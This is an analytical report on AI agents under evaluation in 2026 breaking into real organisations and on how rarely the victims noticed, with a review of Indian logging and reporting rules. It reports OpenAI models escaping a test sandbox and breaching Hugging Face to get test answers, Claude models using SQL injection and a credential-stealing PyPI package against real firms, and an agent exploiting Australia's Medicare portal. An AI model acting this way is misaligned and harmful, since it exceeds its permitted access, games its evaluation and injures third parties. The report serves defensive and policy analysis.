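Intruders used leaked keys long before AI agents could. In 2016, attackers found an AWS key in code on GitHub and used it to reach the private data of 57 million Uber users, as Demir and colleagues recount. According to *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, attackers still steal credentials mainly by targeting people, for example with deceptive emails, rather than by finding them in code. The logging defaults and false alarms described above would help any of these intruders go unnoticed.

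Fast misuse of leaked credentials isn't new. In Xebia's experiment, strangers were already using the key 80 seconds after the engineer published it. An ordinary script can watch for new keys and try them. But a script usually can't read an unfamiliar configuration file, work out which database a password belongs to, or decide which records are relevant to a task. Agents can, so they can use leaked credentials that a script would pass over.

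An agent's speed could make it easier or harder to notice, depending on the account it uses. If it opens 300 files in a minute from an employee's account, it doesn't look like a person, and good monitoring software should flag it. Fast requests are normal on a machine account, so an agent may blend in better there than a human intruder who clicks through files one at a time. In both cases, a fast agent leaves analysts less time to stop it.

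Using several agents in parallel may make an intrusion harder to notice. If ten agents each try keys at different organisations, each organisation sees only a few requests and has no way to know about the rest. Several agents that share one key can also look like an ordinary cloud program running on several servers. But more agents make more requests, and each request is another chance to detect them.

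CERT-In gave specific findings on speed and parallel work only for the criminal campaign, so the disclosed cases do not show that either helped the agents go unnoticed. The agents' reuse of an exposed credential shows only limited persistence. They returned to a key that worked, as a human intruder with a saved password could have done, but this does not show that they patiently tried thousands of others.

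Repeated visits can make an intruder harder to detect, because software that learns an account's normal behaviour from its history may also learn from the intruder's visits. If nobody flags an agent's first connection from a new address, the software may treat that address as normal for the account and ignore the next connection from it.

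## Is the failure peculiar to India or to AI agents?

The failure is probably not peculiar to either, although the evidence about India is thin. AI agents also broke into systems outside India in 2026, and most victims about whom anything is known noticed nothing until an AI company told them. Many victims of human intruders also learn of a breach from someone else. Indian organisations may still miss more intrusions than organisations elsewhere, but the published figures don't allow a direct comparison.

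### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models broke out through an unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents used a malicious dataset to run their own code on a machine that processes data, then collected credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend.

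Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It uses a language model to filter noise out of the signals from its security software, and a combination of several signals exposed the intrusion. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so detection probably took about four days, though it might have taken fewer. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that a serious signal had waited over the weekend.

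OpenAI seems to have noticed the intrusion later than Hugging Face, the victim. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but also that Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intrusion when the two companies' teams made contact. According to a Reuters report that Forlini cited, OpenAI's employees began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had gone public. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose, and its disclosure left open whether the model was commercial or one that anyone can download. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

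The same models also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other online services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. These entries resemble the Indian cases much more closely than the main attack does. OpenAI found them in its own review and said it would continue to notify the owners of the services, but did not say whether any owner had noticed. If none had, the same agents were caught when they broke through a company's servers but went unnoticed by the owners of services where they logged in with exposed credentials.

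### Anthropic's three incidents

Hugging Face's discovery indirectly helped other victims. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched its own test records for similar escapes after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It sent notices to all three on 27 July. By the end of the month it had reached two of them, and neither had detected anything. The earliest incidents dated to April, 88 to 117 days before the notices.

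Each model was supposed to break into a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because Anthropic and its partner Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the setup. The models therefore treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise, at least at first.

The intrusions were not especially subtle. In four runs of one test, Claude could not reach its fictional target and found a real company whose web address matched the target's name. It exploited weaknesses in that company's systems, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another test, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's web application. It read credentials from an exposed debugging page and used SQL injection, an old technique in which an attacker puts database commands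 in the text a visitor submits to a website. The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The remaining incident involved a security company. Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One of them was a scanner that the security company uses to check packages for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic did not say whether this company was one of the two it had reached. If it was, the company had missed what the package did to its scanner.

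Anthropic also missed the intrusions for a long time, although it had records of what its models had done. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew until the July review that the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Checking those logs was an easier task than the victims faced, since they had to pick out the intrusions from their ordinary traffic.

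### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI's intrusion in Australia is the best documented of the undetected cases, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament in November. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) put them in order. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent got in at around four or five in the morning on 19 June, Canberra time (18 June in the United States).

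OpenAI told the agency that the agent had found a way, without an account or password, to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or personal information.

Information Age's timeline shows no action by Services Australia until September. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the agency 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. The message waited almost 36 hours for a daily check, which came on 11 September, 84 days after the intrusion. The cybersecurity team began to test the claim on Monday 14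 September and confirmed the flaw the next day. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock and specialists who test its systems by attacking them. Even so, it apparently didn't find the intrusion in the 54 days before OpenAI did. OpenAI's delay was longer than the agency's. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. OpenAI has since apologised for the intrusion, according to The Straits Times.

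### Canada

The Canadian case, the suspected agent activity against government websites in September, is harder to compare with the others because there was no sign of a compromise. Seth contrasted it with Australia, describing the Canadian case as one in which someone detected suspicious activity but no intrusion succeeded. This is fair but omits who detected the activity and how quickly. Canada's Cyber Security Centre said that its layers of defence were designed to detect and block malicious activity from any source, which does not establish whether they did so in September.

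Detecting an agent that fails to get in also differs from detecting one that succeeds. A failed attempt often produces error messages, and an organisation may block thousands of attempts a day without looking at any of them. The Canadian case is therefore weak evidence of whether Canada would have detected an agent with a working password.

### What separates the detected cases from the rest?

| Incident in 2026 | Who noticed first | Time before the victim noticed or received notice |
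|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | About 4 days |
| Services Australia, June | OpenAI | 84 days |
| Anthropic's three incidents, from April | Anthropic | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Indian organisations | AI companies | Not published |
| Canadian government websites, September | Not published | No sign of a compromise |

For four organisations outside India that AI agents entered, public information shows whether they detected the intrusion. Only Hugging Face did. One detected intrusion can't establish a pattern, but the cases count against some simple explanations.

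The agents' use of valid credentials can't explain every failure. It probably made the Indian intrusions hard to detect, but the undetected cases abroad also involved SQL injection, malware and a flaw in a public web page. Security software has patterns for detecting at least some of these, but the victims still missed them.

Organisations can also detect an agent that has caused no damage. Hugging Face detected the agent even though, according to an employee Forlini quoted, it had issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

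The amount of activity is a more promising explanation. The agents at Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions over several days, and most of the actions failed, so software that combines signals had many to work with. The breach in Australia seems to have taken about an hour, and the malicious package was online for about as long. An agent that logs in with a leaked password and copies some records would produce even fewer signals.

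Hugging Face may also have better monitoring than most organisations, as a technology company that had already built AI into its detection. But the intruder was unusually noisy, so we can't tell from this case whether the noise or the monitoring mattered more. It would help to know what happened at the four services where the same models used exposed credentials. If a well-defended service also missed them, that would suggest the amount of activity mattered more than the quality of the defence.

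The disclosed Indian cases resemble the undetected ones abroad. An Indian organisation that detected an intrusion itself, as Hugging Face did, would not have appeared among them, so a fair comparison has to exclude Hugging Face. That leaves Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached, none of which noticed either. On this comparison, Indian organisations did no worse than those abroad, but three organisations are far too few to show that they did equally well.

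### How often do victims of ordinary breaches find out for themselves?

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates breaches for its clients. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks its consultants investigated in 2025. Mandiant puts this work at more than 500,000 hours, which doesn't show how many breaches there were.

| How the organisation first learned of the breach | 2024 | 2025 |
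|---|---|---|
| Found evidence itself | 43% | 52% |
| External notification | 43% | 34% |
| Message from the attacker | 14% | 14% |

In 2025, almost half of the victims learned of the breach from someone else. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's announcement of the report, Kutscher (2026) took the rise from 43% to 52% in the share of victims who detected the breach themselves as a sign that organisations are getting better at seeing what happens on their own systems. That may be right, but the mix of clients and attackers also changes from year to year, which could affect the figure.

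These figures mostly describe human intruders. Mandiant found that attackers were using AI, for example to write deceptive messages, but did not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. Victims were therefore relying on outsiders to detect intrusions long before AI agents being tested became a problem.

In ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker 44% of the time. An AI agent under test sends no ransom demand, so the organisations it breaks into don't get this warning. Tarre (2026), in *Ransomware victims spot attacks only after data theft*, reported on a survey of more than 1,800 security and IT leaders at organisations with over 1,000 employees. Of the organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack, 49% detected it only after the attackers had stolen data. The survey came from ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring software and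 so benefits if readers think they need more of it, but the figure is consistent with Mandiant's. If about half of large organisations hit by ransomware notice the intruder only after it has stolen data, many will probably miss an intruder that copies data and never returns.

An AI company that reports its own agent doesn't fit neatly into Mandiant's categories, because it is an outsider that also operated the intruder. Victims of agents under test are better off in this respect than victims of spies, who can't usually expect the intruder's operator to tell them which systems were entered. This depends on the developer checking its records and being willing to report what it finds.

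### How long do ordinary intrusions last?

Mandiant also measures dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and discovery. The worldwide median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. According to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026), the median was nine days when victims found the intruder themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them.

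Hugging Face's four days compare well with the nine days, but the 84 days in Australia and the three to four months in Anthropic's earliest incidents are much longer than 25 days. These longer times don't necessarily mean that agents are harder to find than human intruders. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Such intruders try to read without being seen. The agents under test also mostly read, though there is no sign that they were trying to hide, so they are more comparable to spies than to the extortionists whose cases lower Mandiant's overall median.

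The delays also depend on when the developers decided to look. Once Anthropic started looking, it found its three incidents in two days. If it had started in May, the earliest victims would have heard within weeks, even if their own monitoring had been the same. The delay of three to four months was therefore due more to Anthropic's wait than to the difficulty of detecting its agents.

By the time an organisation learns of an intrusion, it may have deleted the evidence. Mandiant says organisations normally keep logs for 90 days, and warns that this is too short for the longest intrusions. An organisation with that policy would have had six days left to look up the Australian intrusion when it read OpenAI's email. Anthropic's notice of 27 July would have come too late for a victim to check anything that happened before 28 April, so the victim would have had to rely on the developer's account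 of what the agent had done.

Mandiant's figures include only breaches that somebody eventually discovered, because a victim that never finds out doesn't hire an investigator. Organisations therefore probably detect fewer than 52% of intrusions on their own, perhaps far fewer, and the true median dwell time is probably longer. Organisations that can afford Mandiant are presumably also better defended than most.

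The worldwide averages can't be used to compare victims in India, or in the Asia-Pacific region as a whole, with those in Europe or America. But they give a rough idea of how surprising CERT-In's "none" would be if its organisations were typical clients of Mandiant. With a detection rate of 52%, each organisation has a 48% chance of missing an intruder. Two organisations would both miss their intruders 23% of the time, three 11% of the time and five only 2.5% of the time. If CERT-In had picked five or more breached organisations at random and found that none had noticed, there would be good reason to suspect that they were worse than average. But it did not pick them at random, and a sample drawn only from the 34% of Mandiant's victims who learned of the breach from an outsider would also show no detections.

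### What do surveys show about monitoring in India?

*India Trends and Developments* (Roy Chowdhury and Bhatnagar, 2025), part of a legal guide from the publisher Chambers, reports that nearly 73% of Indian organisations do not know whether anyone has ever attacked them. Roy Chowdhury and Bhatnagar, from the law firm JSA, credit the figure to a "Cyber Security Maturity Survey" that formed part of a larger report on threats. The same survey found that 57% of organisations lacked cyber hygiene practices, meaning routine upkeep such as installing updates and using strong passwords.

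The 73% figure is alarming if accurate, but it is weak evidence. Roy Chowdhury and Bhatnagar described the respondents only as organisations across India, which could mean 50 small shops or 2,000 banks and hospitals. The result would also depend on who answered, since a head of security may know about an attack that the finance director has never heard of.

The wording is also ambiguous. "Unaware if they have ever been attacked" could mean that respondents chose "don't know", or that they had not noticed an attack and the researchers inferred that they couldn't tell. An organisation that answers "don't know" isn't necessarily worse at monitoring than one that answers "no". It may just be more honest, since nobody can rule out an intruder who left no trace. The word "attacked" is vague too. Automated programs try passwords on practically every machine connected to the internet, and if that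 counts as an attack, almost every organisation has been attacked.

Even a well-designed survey of Indian organisations couldn't show that India has a particular problem without answers to the same question from similar organisations elsewhere. Perhaps 73% of small businesses in Australia would say the same. ExtraHop's 49% can't be used for this comparison because it describes large organisations that already knew they had suffered a ransomware attack.

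Some Indian institutions clearly do monitor their systems. Seth cited government figures for ECINET, the Election Commission's digital platform, which countered more than 6.8 million malicious hits on a day of vote counting in May 2026. The platform received about 30 million hits a minute that day. This shows that monitoring varies a great deal within India, which a national average would hide. The Commission might still have missed an AI agent, because recognising a single intruder with stolen credentials is harder than blocking a large volume of hostile traffic.

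### A deficit in India, or a problem everywhere?

There is a reasonable case that India has a monitoring deficit of its own. None of the affected organisations detected the agents, and the reused credential and the partial repairs after the criminal campaign suggest weak follow-up as well. The survey figures also suggest a deficit, though they may be unreliable. A country where many organisations have gone online quickly and can't afford security staff could plausibly have more unread logs than a richer one.

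But nearly every item in that case has a counterpart abroad. The models that attacked Hugging Face also found working credentials exposed publicly, on services whose country OpenAI did not specify. An Australian agency with analysts on duty around the clock apparently missed an intruder for 84 days. Almost half of Mandiant's clients, who are probably better protected than the average Indian company, learned of their intrusions from someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more expertise in AI agents than any of their agents' victims, yet they took weeks or months to notice what those agents were doing.

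Organisations everywhere may often miss quiet intruders, and Indian ones may miss somewhat more of them. The disclosed cases would look the same whether or not Indian organisations do worse, since even a small general weakness is enough to produce a few victims who noticed nothing. The cases are therefore not evidence of a special Indian failing, but that does not mean Indian monitoring is good.

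The AI companies could answer much of this question. A developer that has reviewed its records knows which organisations its agents entered, how they got in and which country each system was in. If the developer asked every victim whether they had noticed the intrusion, and published the answers by country and method of entry, others could compare Indian organisations with foreign ones that faced the same agents. The comparison would need more victims than the companies have publicly described so far, and a count of failed attempts.

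## What were Indian organisations already required to log and report?

In October 2026, Indian companies and government bodies had to keep logs of their computer systems for 180 days. They also had to report unauthorised access to CERT-In within six hours of noticing or hearing about it. No general rule then in force expressly required them to read the logs. The government had published a rule requiring monitoring, but it covers only personal data and takes effect in May 2027. CERT-In had recommended monitoring earlier in the year but had not made it compulsory. Some regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India, set stricter rules for the businesses they supervise, but CERT-In did not say which sectors the affected organisations belonged to.

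### The 2022 Directions

The general duties come from CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act*, dated 28 April 2022. They apply to service providers, data centres, companies, government organisations and intermediaries (businesses that carry or store other people's data). The Directions do not exempt small companies.

The Directions were due to take effect at the end of June 2022, according to the Internet Society's *Internet impact Brief* (2022). CERT-In appears not to have changed the logging and reporting duties since. It repeated the six-hour rule in May 2026, and JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026), published the following month, still cited the 2022 text as the rule's source.

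Organisations must switch on logs for all their computer systems and keep them securely for a rolling 180 days, twice the period that Mandiant described as normal. After Anthropic's longest delay of 117 days, an organisation that followed the Indian rule would still have had 63 days to look up the intrusion in its logs.

The Directions also require organisations to keep the logs within Indian jurisdiction, but CERT-In relaxed this in its answers to frequently asked questions (FAQs) in May 2022. According to JSA (2022), a company may store its logs abroad if it can produce them for CERT-In within a reasonable time.

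CERT-In did not specify in the Directions which events a log must record. With AWS's default settings, for example, the furniture retailer's log would not show who read which invoice. The retailer could argue that this log covers its cloud system, and CERT-In could reply that "all" systems must include the storage service. If the retailer saves no copy of the log, it breaks the rule either way, because AWS lets customers look back only 90 days by default. If it saves copies, it may well comply and still have no record of what an agent read.

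Two less prominent duties could help an investigator. Organisations must synchronise their clocks with official Indian time servers or an equally accurate source, so if an AI company reports that its agent read a database at 14:03:20, the database's owner can find the matching log entry. Cloud and server rental companies must also keep their customers' names, contact details and internet addresses for at least five years after a customer leaves. These records could show who was behind a strange connection from a rented server, if the rental company follows Indian rules.

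### When do the six hours begin?

CERT-In lists 20 kinds of incident that organisations must report, including "Unauthorised access of IT systems/data", data breaches and data leaks. If an AI agent reads business records without permission, that counts as unauthorised access, whether or not the records contain personal data. The list mentions AI systems only as targets of attacks.

The six hours run from "noticing such incidents or being brought to notice about such incidents". Before 2022, organisations had to report "within a reasonable time", according to the law firm Hunton. The official definition of a cyber incident, also quoted by Hunton, covers any "real or suspected" adverse event, so an organisation can't safely wait until it is certain. If an analyst sees an unknown address copying invoices and suspects an intruder, the six hours have probably begun.

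The words "being brought to notice" cover warnings from outside the organisation. If an AI company had emailed the retailer about its agent, the retailer would have had to report the intrusion to CERT-In within six hours and supply its logs with the report. The Directions make no exception for incidents that CERT-In already knows about, so the same presumably applies if the warning comes from CERT-In. The report could still be useful, because the retailer's logs might contain something that the AI company's records do not. CERT-In should also know whom to contact, since every organisation has to give it the name, email address and phone number of a contact person.

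It is less clear whether the six-hour deadline runs from when a warning arrives or from when someone reads it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat in an unchecked inbox for almost 36 hours. If an Indian agency had received it, a deadline counted from arrival would have passed about 30 hours before anyone read the email. Counting from when someone reads the warning seems fairer, since nobody can report what they haven't read, but it favours organisations that rarely check their inboxes.

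Khaitan & Co's *Decoding the new CERT In Directions*, a law firm's summary of the FAQs, explains that an organisation can't use a contract to transfer or remove its reporting duty, and that confidentiality clauses don't excuse a failure to report. A retailer whose contractor runs its database must therefore make sure that an intrusion is reported to CERT-In.

CERT-In named no victims in its October advisory, so reading it would not have started the six-hour reporting period for an affected organisation. If neither CERT-In nor the AI companies contacted the organisations privately, that period may never have begun.

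### Logs that nobody has to read

Of the three companies imagined earlier, the one that kept no record of database reads might have broken the Directions. The company with a complete log that nobody opened would have complied, as long as it kept the log for 180 days and reported the intrusion once told about it. CERT-In could argue that the third company, whose analyst dismissed an alert, had noticed a suspected incident and failed to report it. That company would then be in more legal trouble than the one that never opened its log, even though it had paid for monitoring.

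CERT-In warned of "punitive action" against organisations that do not comply with the Directions, but an organisation does not break them merely by failing to notice an intruder. A manager who worries mainly about penalties therefore has little reason to spend money on reading logs, even though an intruder nobody notices can do more damage.

CERT-In does not routinely read the logs itself. The legal publisher Conventus Law reported that, according to the FAQs, the agency asks for information in connection with incidents and not under continuing arrangements. An organisation can therefore keep a log for 180 days and then delete it without anyone having read it. According to JSA's summary of the FAQs, once an incident that went undetected for a long time is reported, CERT-In will analyse it to find gaps in the organisation's security practices.

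The purpose of the Directions helps explain the gap. CERT-In explained in the preamble that organisations often lacked the information it needed to investigate an incident, or could not readily produce it. It wrote the logging rule to preserve evidence. The rule could serve that purpose well in the disclosed cases, where an AI company can say when its agent got in and the victim can then look up what happened in its logs.

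### The data protection Act and Rules

India's newer data protection law, which Parliament passed in August 2023, comes much closer to requiring detection. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) places most duties on the "data fiduciary", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The furniture retailer is the data fiduciary for its customers' addresses, even if they are stored on AWS's computers. A data fiduciary must take reasonable safeguards to prevent breaches. If a breach happens, it must inform every person affected and the Data Protection Board, a new regulator.

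Rule 6 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) requires organisations to use "appropriate logs, monitoring and review" so that they can detect unauthorised access to personal data, and to keep the logs for a year. A complete log that nobody reads would not satisfy the rule. The Data Protection Board has not yet had a case in which to decide how much monitoring is "appropriate". A weekly check might be enough for a small shop but not for a hospital.

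Under rule 7, an organisation that becomes aware of a breach must tell each affected person without delay what happened, what the consequences may be and what they can do to protect themselves. It must also send the Board a first description without delay and a fuller report within 72 hours, including any findings about who caused the breach.

| | 2022 Directions | Data protection Act and Rules |
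|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2022 | From May 2027 |
| Data covered | All | Personal data |
| Keep logs for | 180 days | One year |
| Monitor access | No express duty | Required |
| Report to | CERT-In | The Board and each affected person |
| Deadline | Six hours after noticing or being told | Without delay after becoming aware, with details to the Board within 72 hours |

The duty to notify has the same weakness as CERT-In's six-hour rule, because it begins only when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. But an organisation that misses a breach because it does not monitor will be breaking rule 6. The Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) for inadequate safeguards and ₹200 crore for failing to notify, so an organisation could be fined more for not monitoring than for detecting a breach and not reporting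 it.

None of these duties applied in October 2026. According to India Code, the relevant sections of the Act start 18 months after 13 November 2025, which is 13 May 2027. Sharma, in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*, gave the same date for the main operational rules. The privacy association IAPP reported that the minister responsible, Ashwini Vaishnaw, intended to seek an amendment to shorten the transition. He seems not to have obtained it, because Mohan (2026), in *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test*, described financial companies as still preparing for the Act at the end of November 2026. The government issued an order under the Act that autumn, but India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) described it as dealing with audits and with consent for children and people with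 disabilities.

Section 43A of the Information Technology Act, an older provision in force until May 2027, makes companies liable for negligent security of sensitive personal data, such as passwords, bank details and health records. LLB Mania's *DPDP Act 2023 FAQ* explains that this section and its rules lapse when the new duties begin. The affected organisations may therefore already have been required to take reasonable steps to secure some of their records. CERT-In mentioned personal data in the disclosed cases but did not say whether any of it was sensitive.

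### Is reading personal data a breach?

An AI agent that queries a customer database without permission very probably causes a "personal data breach" under the Act. The term includes any unauthorised processing that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of personal data. "Processing" means a wholly or partly automated operation on the data, and the Act lists retrieval as an example. The agent retrieves the data automatically, and the data reaches a company that had no right to see it. This compromises confidentiality even if the agent does not alter, publish or misuse anything.

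The definition does not require a human reader, so it can apply even if no employee of the AI company looked at the records. Someone could also later read a copy in the record of the agent's run. The Act excludes public data only if the person it describes made it public or somebody had a legal duty to publish it. A programmer who accidentally publishes a password meets neither condition. Business records without personal data, such as a list of wholesale prices, fall outside the Act but are covered by CERT-In's Directions.

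The Act's definition of a personal data breach has been in force since November 2025, but its duty to notify affected people was not yet in force in October 2026. An Indian customer whose records an agent had read could therefore be the victim of a breach under the Act but have no right under it to be told.

### What CERT-In had advised in 2026

CERT-In had warned organisations about AI twice before the October advisory. It issued the first warning, advisory CIAD-2026-0020, on 26 April and rated it high severity. The advisory's central claim, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026), was that frontier models (the most advanced ones) such as Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 could find software flaws, develop ways to exploit them and carry out multi-stage attacks without human help. Outlook Business' *AI Cyber Risks Surge* gave the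 advisory's title as "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks" and also stressed the search for flaws in source code.

The disclosed cases required no such skill. However, the April advisory included a threat fairly close to what happened, which CyberPeace's *India Raises the Alarm* listed as AI agents that scan cloud systems, company networks and the interfaces between programs, and work out possible routes of attack. For small firms, the consultancy Tsaaro passed on measures such as dividing the internal network into zones, closing unused ports and disabling old remote-access systems. These measures limit where an intruder can go, but do not reveal passwords in public code.

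The second document, CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (25 May 2026, 38 pages), gave more advice on detection. It told organisations to assume that an intruder may already have got in. It recommended collecting logs in one place, connecting events from different systems and looking for unusual behaviour, including in cloud logs and in the use of programming interfaces. It warned that fixed rules and known attack patterns would no longer be sufficient. It also recommended threat hunting for suspicious account activity and testing whether monitoring detects attacks.

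The blueprint covered exposed credentials only briefly. It listed "secrets management", which means storing and replacing passwords and keys safely, as one of several measures for securing applications. It also recommended least privilege, supervision of the accounts that programs use, and cancelling credentials during an incident. It set detailed time targets for fixing software vulnerabilities, but none for cancelling a leaked key. For a known and exploited flaw in an internet-facing system, it recommended that organisations contain the flaw at once and patch it, mitigate it or remove it from exposure within 12 hours where feasible. It recommended fixing high-severity flaws within five days.

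Under the blueprint's schedule, organisations should enable security logs and basic monitoring within seven days, and start behaviour-based detection and threat hunting between days 8 and 30. An organisation that followed it from the day of publication would have had basic monitoring by 1 June and threat hunting by 24 June. Without dates for the disclosed intrusions, it is impossible to tell how many happened after that.

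Organisations did not have to follow the blueprint. CERT-In wrote that they "are encouraged" to follow it according to their risks, and JSA described it as guidance, not binding regulation. It could still acquire some legal weight. JSA called it a detailed benchmark and a sign of what regulators will expect, and the Data Protection Board may well compare an organisation's safeguards with what CERT-In had publicly recommended when it decides whether they were reasonable. The exception is the blueprint's reminder to report incidents within six hours, which the Directions already required.

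A small company would struggle to carry out the whole blueprint in 60 days, especially without security staff. CERT-In's website also has a separate document, *15 Elemental Cyber Defense Controls for Micro, Small, and Medium Enterprises*.

### Did the AI companies have to report?

CERT-In repeatedly called the AI companies' disclosures voluntary, which suggests that it did not regard them as compulsory. But a security advisory is not a legal ruling, and CERT-In may only have meant that the companies came forward before anyone asked.

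The 2022 Directions might have applied to the AI providers. They plainly bind Indian AI companies, but CERT-In did not say where the providers were based. The case for applying the Directions to foreign providers depends largely on the FAQs. Khaitan & Co reported that, under the FAQs, the Directions apply to "any entity whatsoever" if an offence or contravention involves a computer in India. Conventus Law added that the Directions cover businesses that serve Indian users without a presence in India, and that such businesses must name a contact person for CERT-In.

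The disclosed cases plausibly involved a contravention of Section 43 of the Information Technology Act, which makes anyone who accesses a computer or copies its data without the owner's permission liable to pay compensation. An AI company could reply that the agent acted outside its instructions, and Indian courts would have to decide whether that matters. The computer's location could also matter, because an Indian organisation's database may be on a rented server in Singapore.

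The FAQs are a weak basis for a duty because CERT-In (2022) describes them as "not a legal document" and says they do not amend the Act or the rules under it. A foreign company could argue that any duty must come from the wording of the Directions themselves.

Even a company that the Directions bind could argue that it has to report only incidents on its own systems. The Directions contain no such limit. They require companies to report the listed incidents within six hours of noticing them, and a developer that finds an Indian database in its agent's records has noticed unauthorised access. But this literal reading is too broad, because it would also require a report from any company that read about a breach in the newspaper. The other duties fit the victim better, such as the duty to send CERT-In the logs of the reporting organisation's own systems. CERT-In could reasonably require reports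 from both the victim and the company that operated the intruder, but it does not appear to have taken this middle position publicly.

The data protection Act is no clearer. It will apply to processing in India, and to processing abroad only if connected with offering goods or services to people in India. An agent run from another country might count as processing data in India when it queries an Indian database. But the duty to notify people of a breach seems to fall on the organisation that held the data, and it does not begin until May 2027.

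CERT-In has a stronger power under section 70B once it knows which company to ask. It can demand information from service providers, companies and "any other person", which is broad enough to include an AI developer that the reporting duty might not cover. CERT-In could ask for the times of each intrusion, the addresses the agent used and the records the agent read, but might struggle to enforce this demand against a company with no office or assets in India.

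## Would the measures recommended by CERT-In and Indian practitioners have worked?

Cancelling the exposed credentials would almost certainly have worked wherever an AI agent relied on them, even if the organisation's monitoring was poor. Better monitoring might have revealed the agents, but there seems to be little published evidence on how often it catches intruders with valid credentials. Some of the practitioners' advice was about the AI agents an organisation runs itself, so it would have made no difference to an agent from outside. CERT-In also gave AI developers advice that could have stopped the intrusions at their source.

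### What did CERT-In recommend?

According to Kanchwala, who cited the technology site Digit, CERT-In told businesses to look for exposed credentials in their code and configuration, replace leaked keys, delete unused applications and give cloud accounts only the access they need. It also advised organisations that confirm unauthorised access to treat their systems as compromised until forensic checks clear them.

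CERT-In gave AI developers a longer list. It asked them to keep test environments separate from live systems, restrict network access and use fake credentials in tests. It also asked them to give each run of an agent its own short-lived identity and keep logs that resist tampering. Kanchwala reported that CERT-In also asked developers to block the reuse of third parties' credentials and notify CERT-In and the affected organisations promptly.

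The four measures for businesses all keep intruders out or limit what they can reach. None of them detects an intruder who is already inside, although nobody had noticed the intrusions that preceded them. The emphasis on prevention still makes sense, because CERT-In had found that the root weaknesses were conventional, and closing a known gap is usually cheaper than monitoring it constantly. For detection, CERT-In's May blueprint had already recommended central logging and threat hunting.

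### What did practitioners recommend?

Business Standard asked four company executives about the advisory the next day. Chhabra, of Acronis, said valid access makes an intrusion invisible. Ganesh Iyer, who runs the security firm Trellix in India and neighbouring countries, said businesses that use AI to defend their networks should ask for concrete evidence that the AI can identify misuse of a valid credential and follow activity across systems in real time.

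Sunil Sharma, who heads Indian sales at the security firm Sophos, said organisations should treat each AI agent as a distinct identity with only the permissions its task needs. He also told them to secure credentials, retain logs, monitor continuously, separate testing from live systems and rehearse how they would respond to an incident at two in the morning. Atul Arya, the founder of Blackstraw, which helps companies adopt digital technology, would let agents act freely on low-risk tasks that are easy to undo, but wanted a human involved in "anything consequential or irreversible".

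Jaydeep Singh, general manager for India at the security firm Kaspersky, told the Press Trust of India that organisations should treat AI agents as part of their attack surface from the first day, Kanchwala reported. An attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to get in.

Four of these five people work for companies that sell security products. Arya doesn't, but his company may benefit if clients believe they can use agents safely. These interests don't make the advice wrong. Iyer's advice is slightly inconvenient for his own industry, because it gives customers a reason to reject a product that fails the test.

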